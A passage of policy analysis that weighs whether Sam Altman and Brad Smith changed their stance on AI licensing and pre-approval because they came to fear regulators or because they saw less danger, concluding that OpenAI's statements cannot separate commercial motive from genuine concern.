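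### Did they come to see less danger?

Altman gave Schatz a more personal reason, saying that policy could easily go too far and that experience had made him "more afraid" of this. His view of regulation had changed, though his view of AI may not have. Many people become more sceptical of government after dealing with regulators in several countries, so his explanation is believable, though also convenient.

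Altman does not seem to have decided that AI was safer than he had thought. In his written testimony he warned that the abilities that made artificial general intelligence useful would also create new risks, and he was confident that developers would build it during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He had told the Senate in 2023 that licensing was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, and by his own timetable that approach was well under way when he called prior approval disastrous.

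Smith gave less explanation for his change of position. In 2023 he argued for licences because nobody knew how large the risks were. In May 2025 he opposed pre-approval because it would slow innovation, and he did not claim that the risks had become easier to judge.

The events of 2026 fit a greater fear of slow regulators at OpenAI better than a lower estimate of the danger. OpenAI wanted compulsory rules once it had a model it considered critical, so it evidently still took the risks seriously. But it avoided asking for the part of its 2023 plan that would let an agency hold a product back. Commercial interest would lead a company to the same position, and OpenAI's public statements are not enough to tell the two motives apart.
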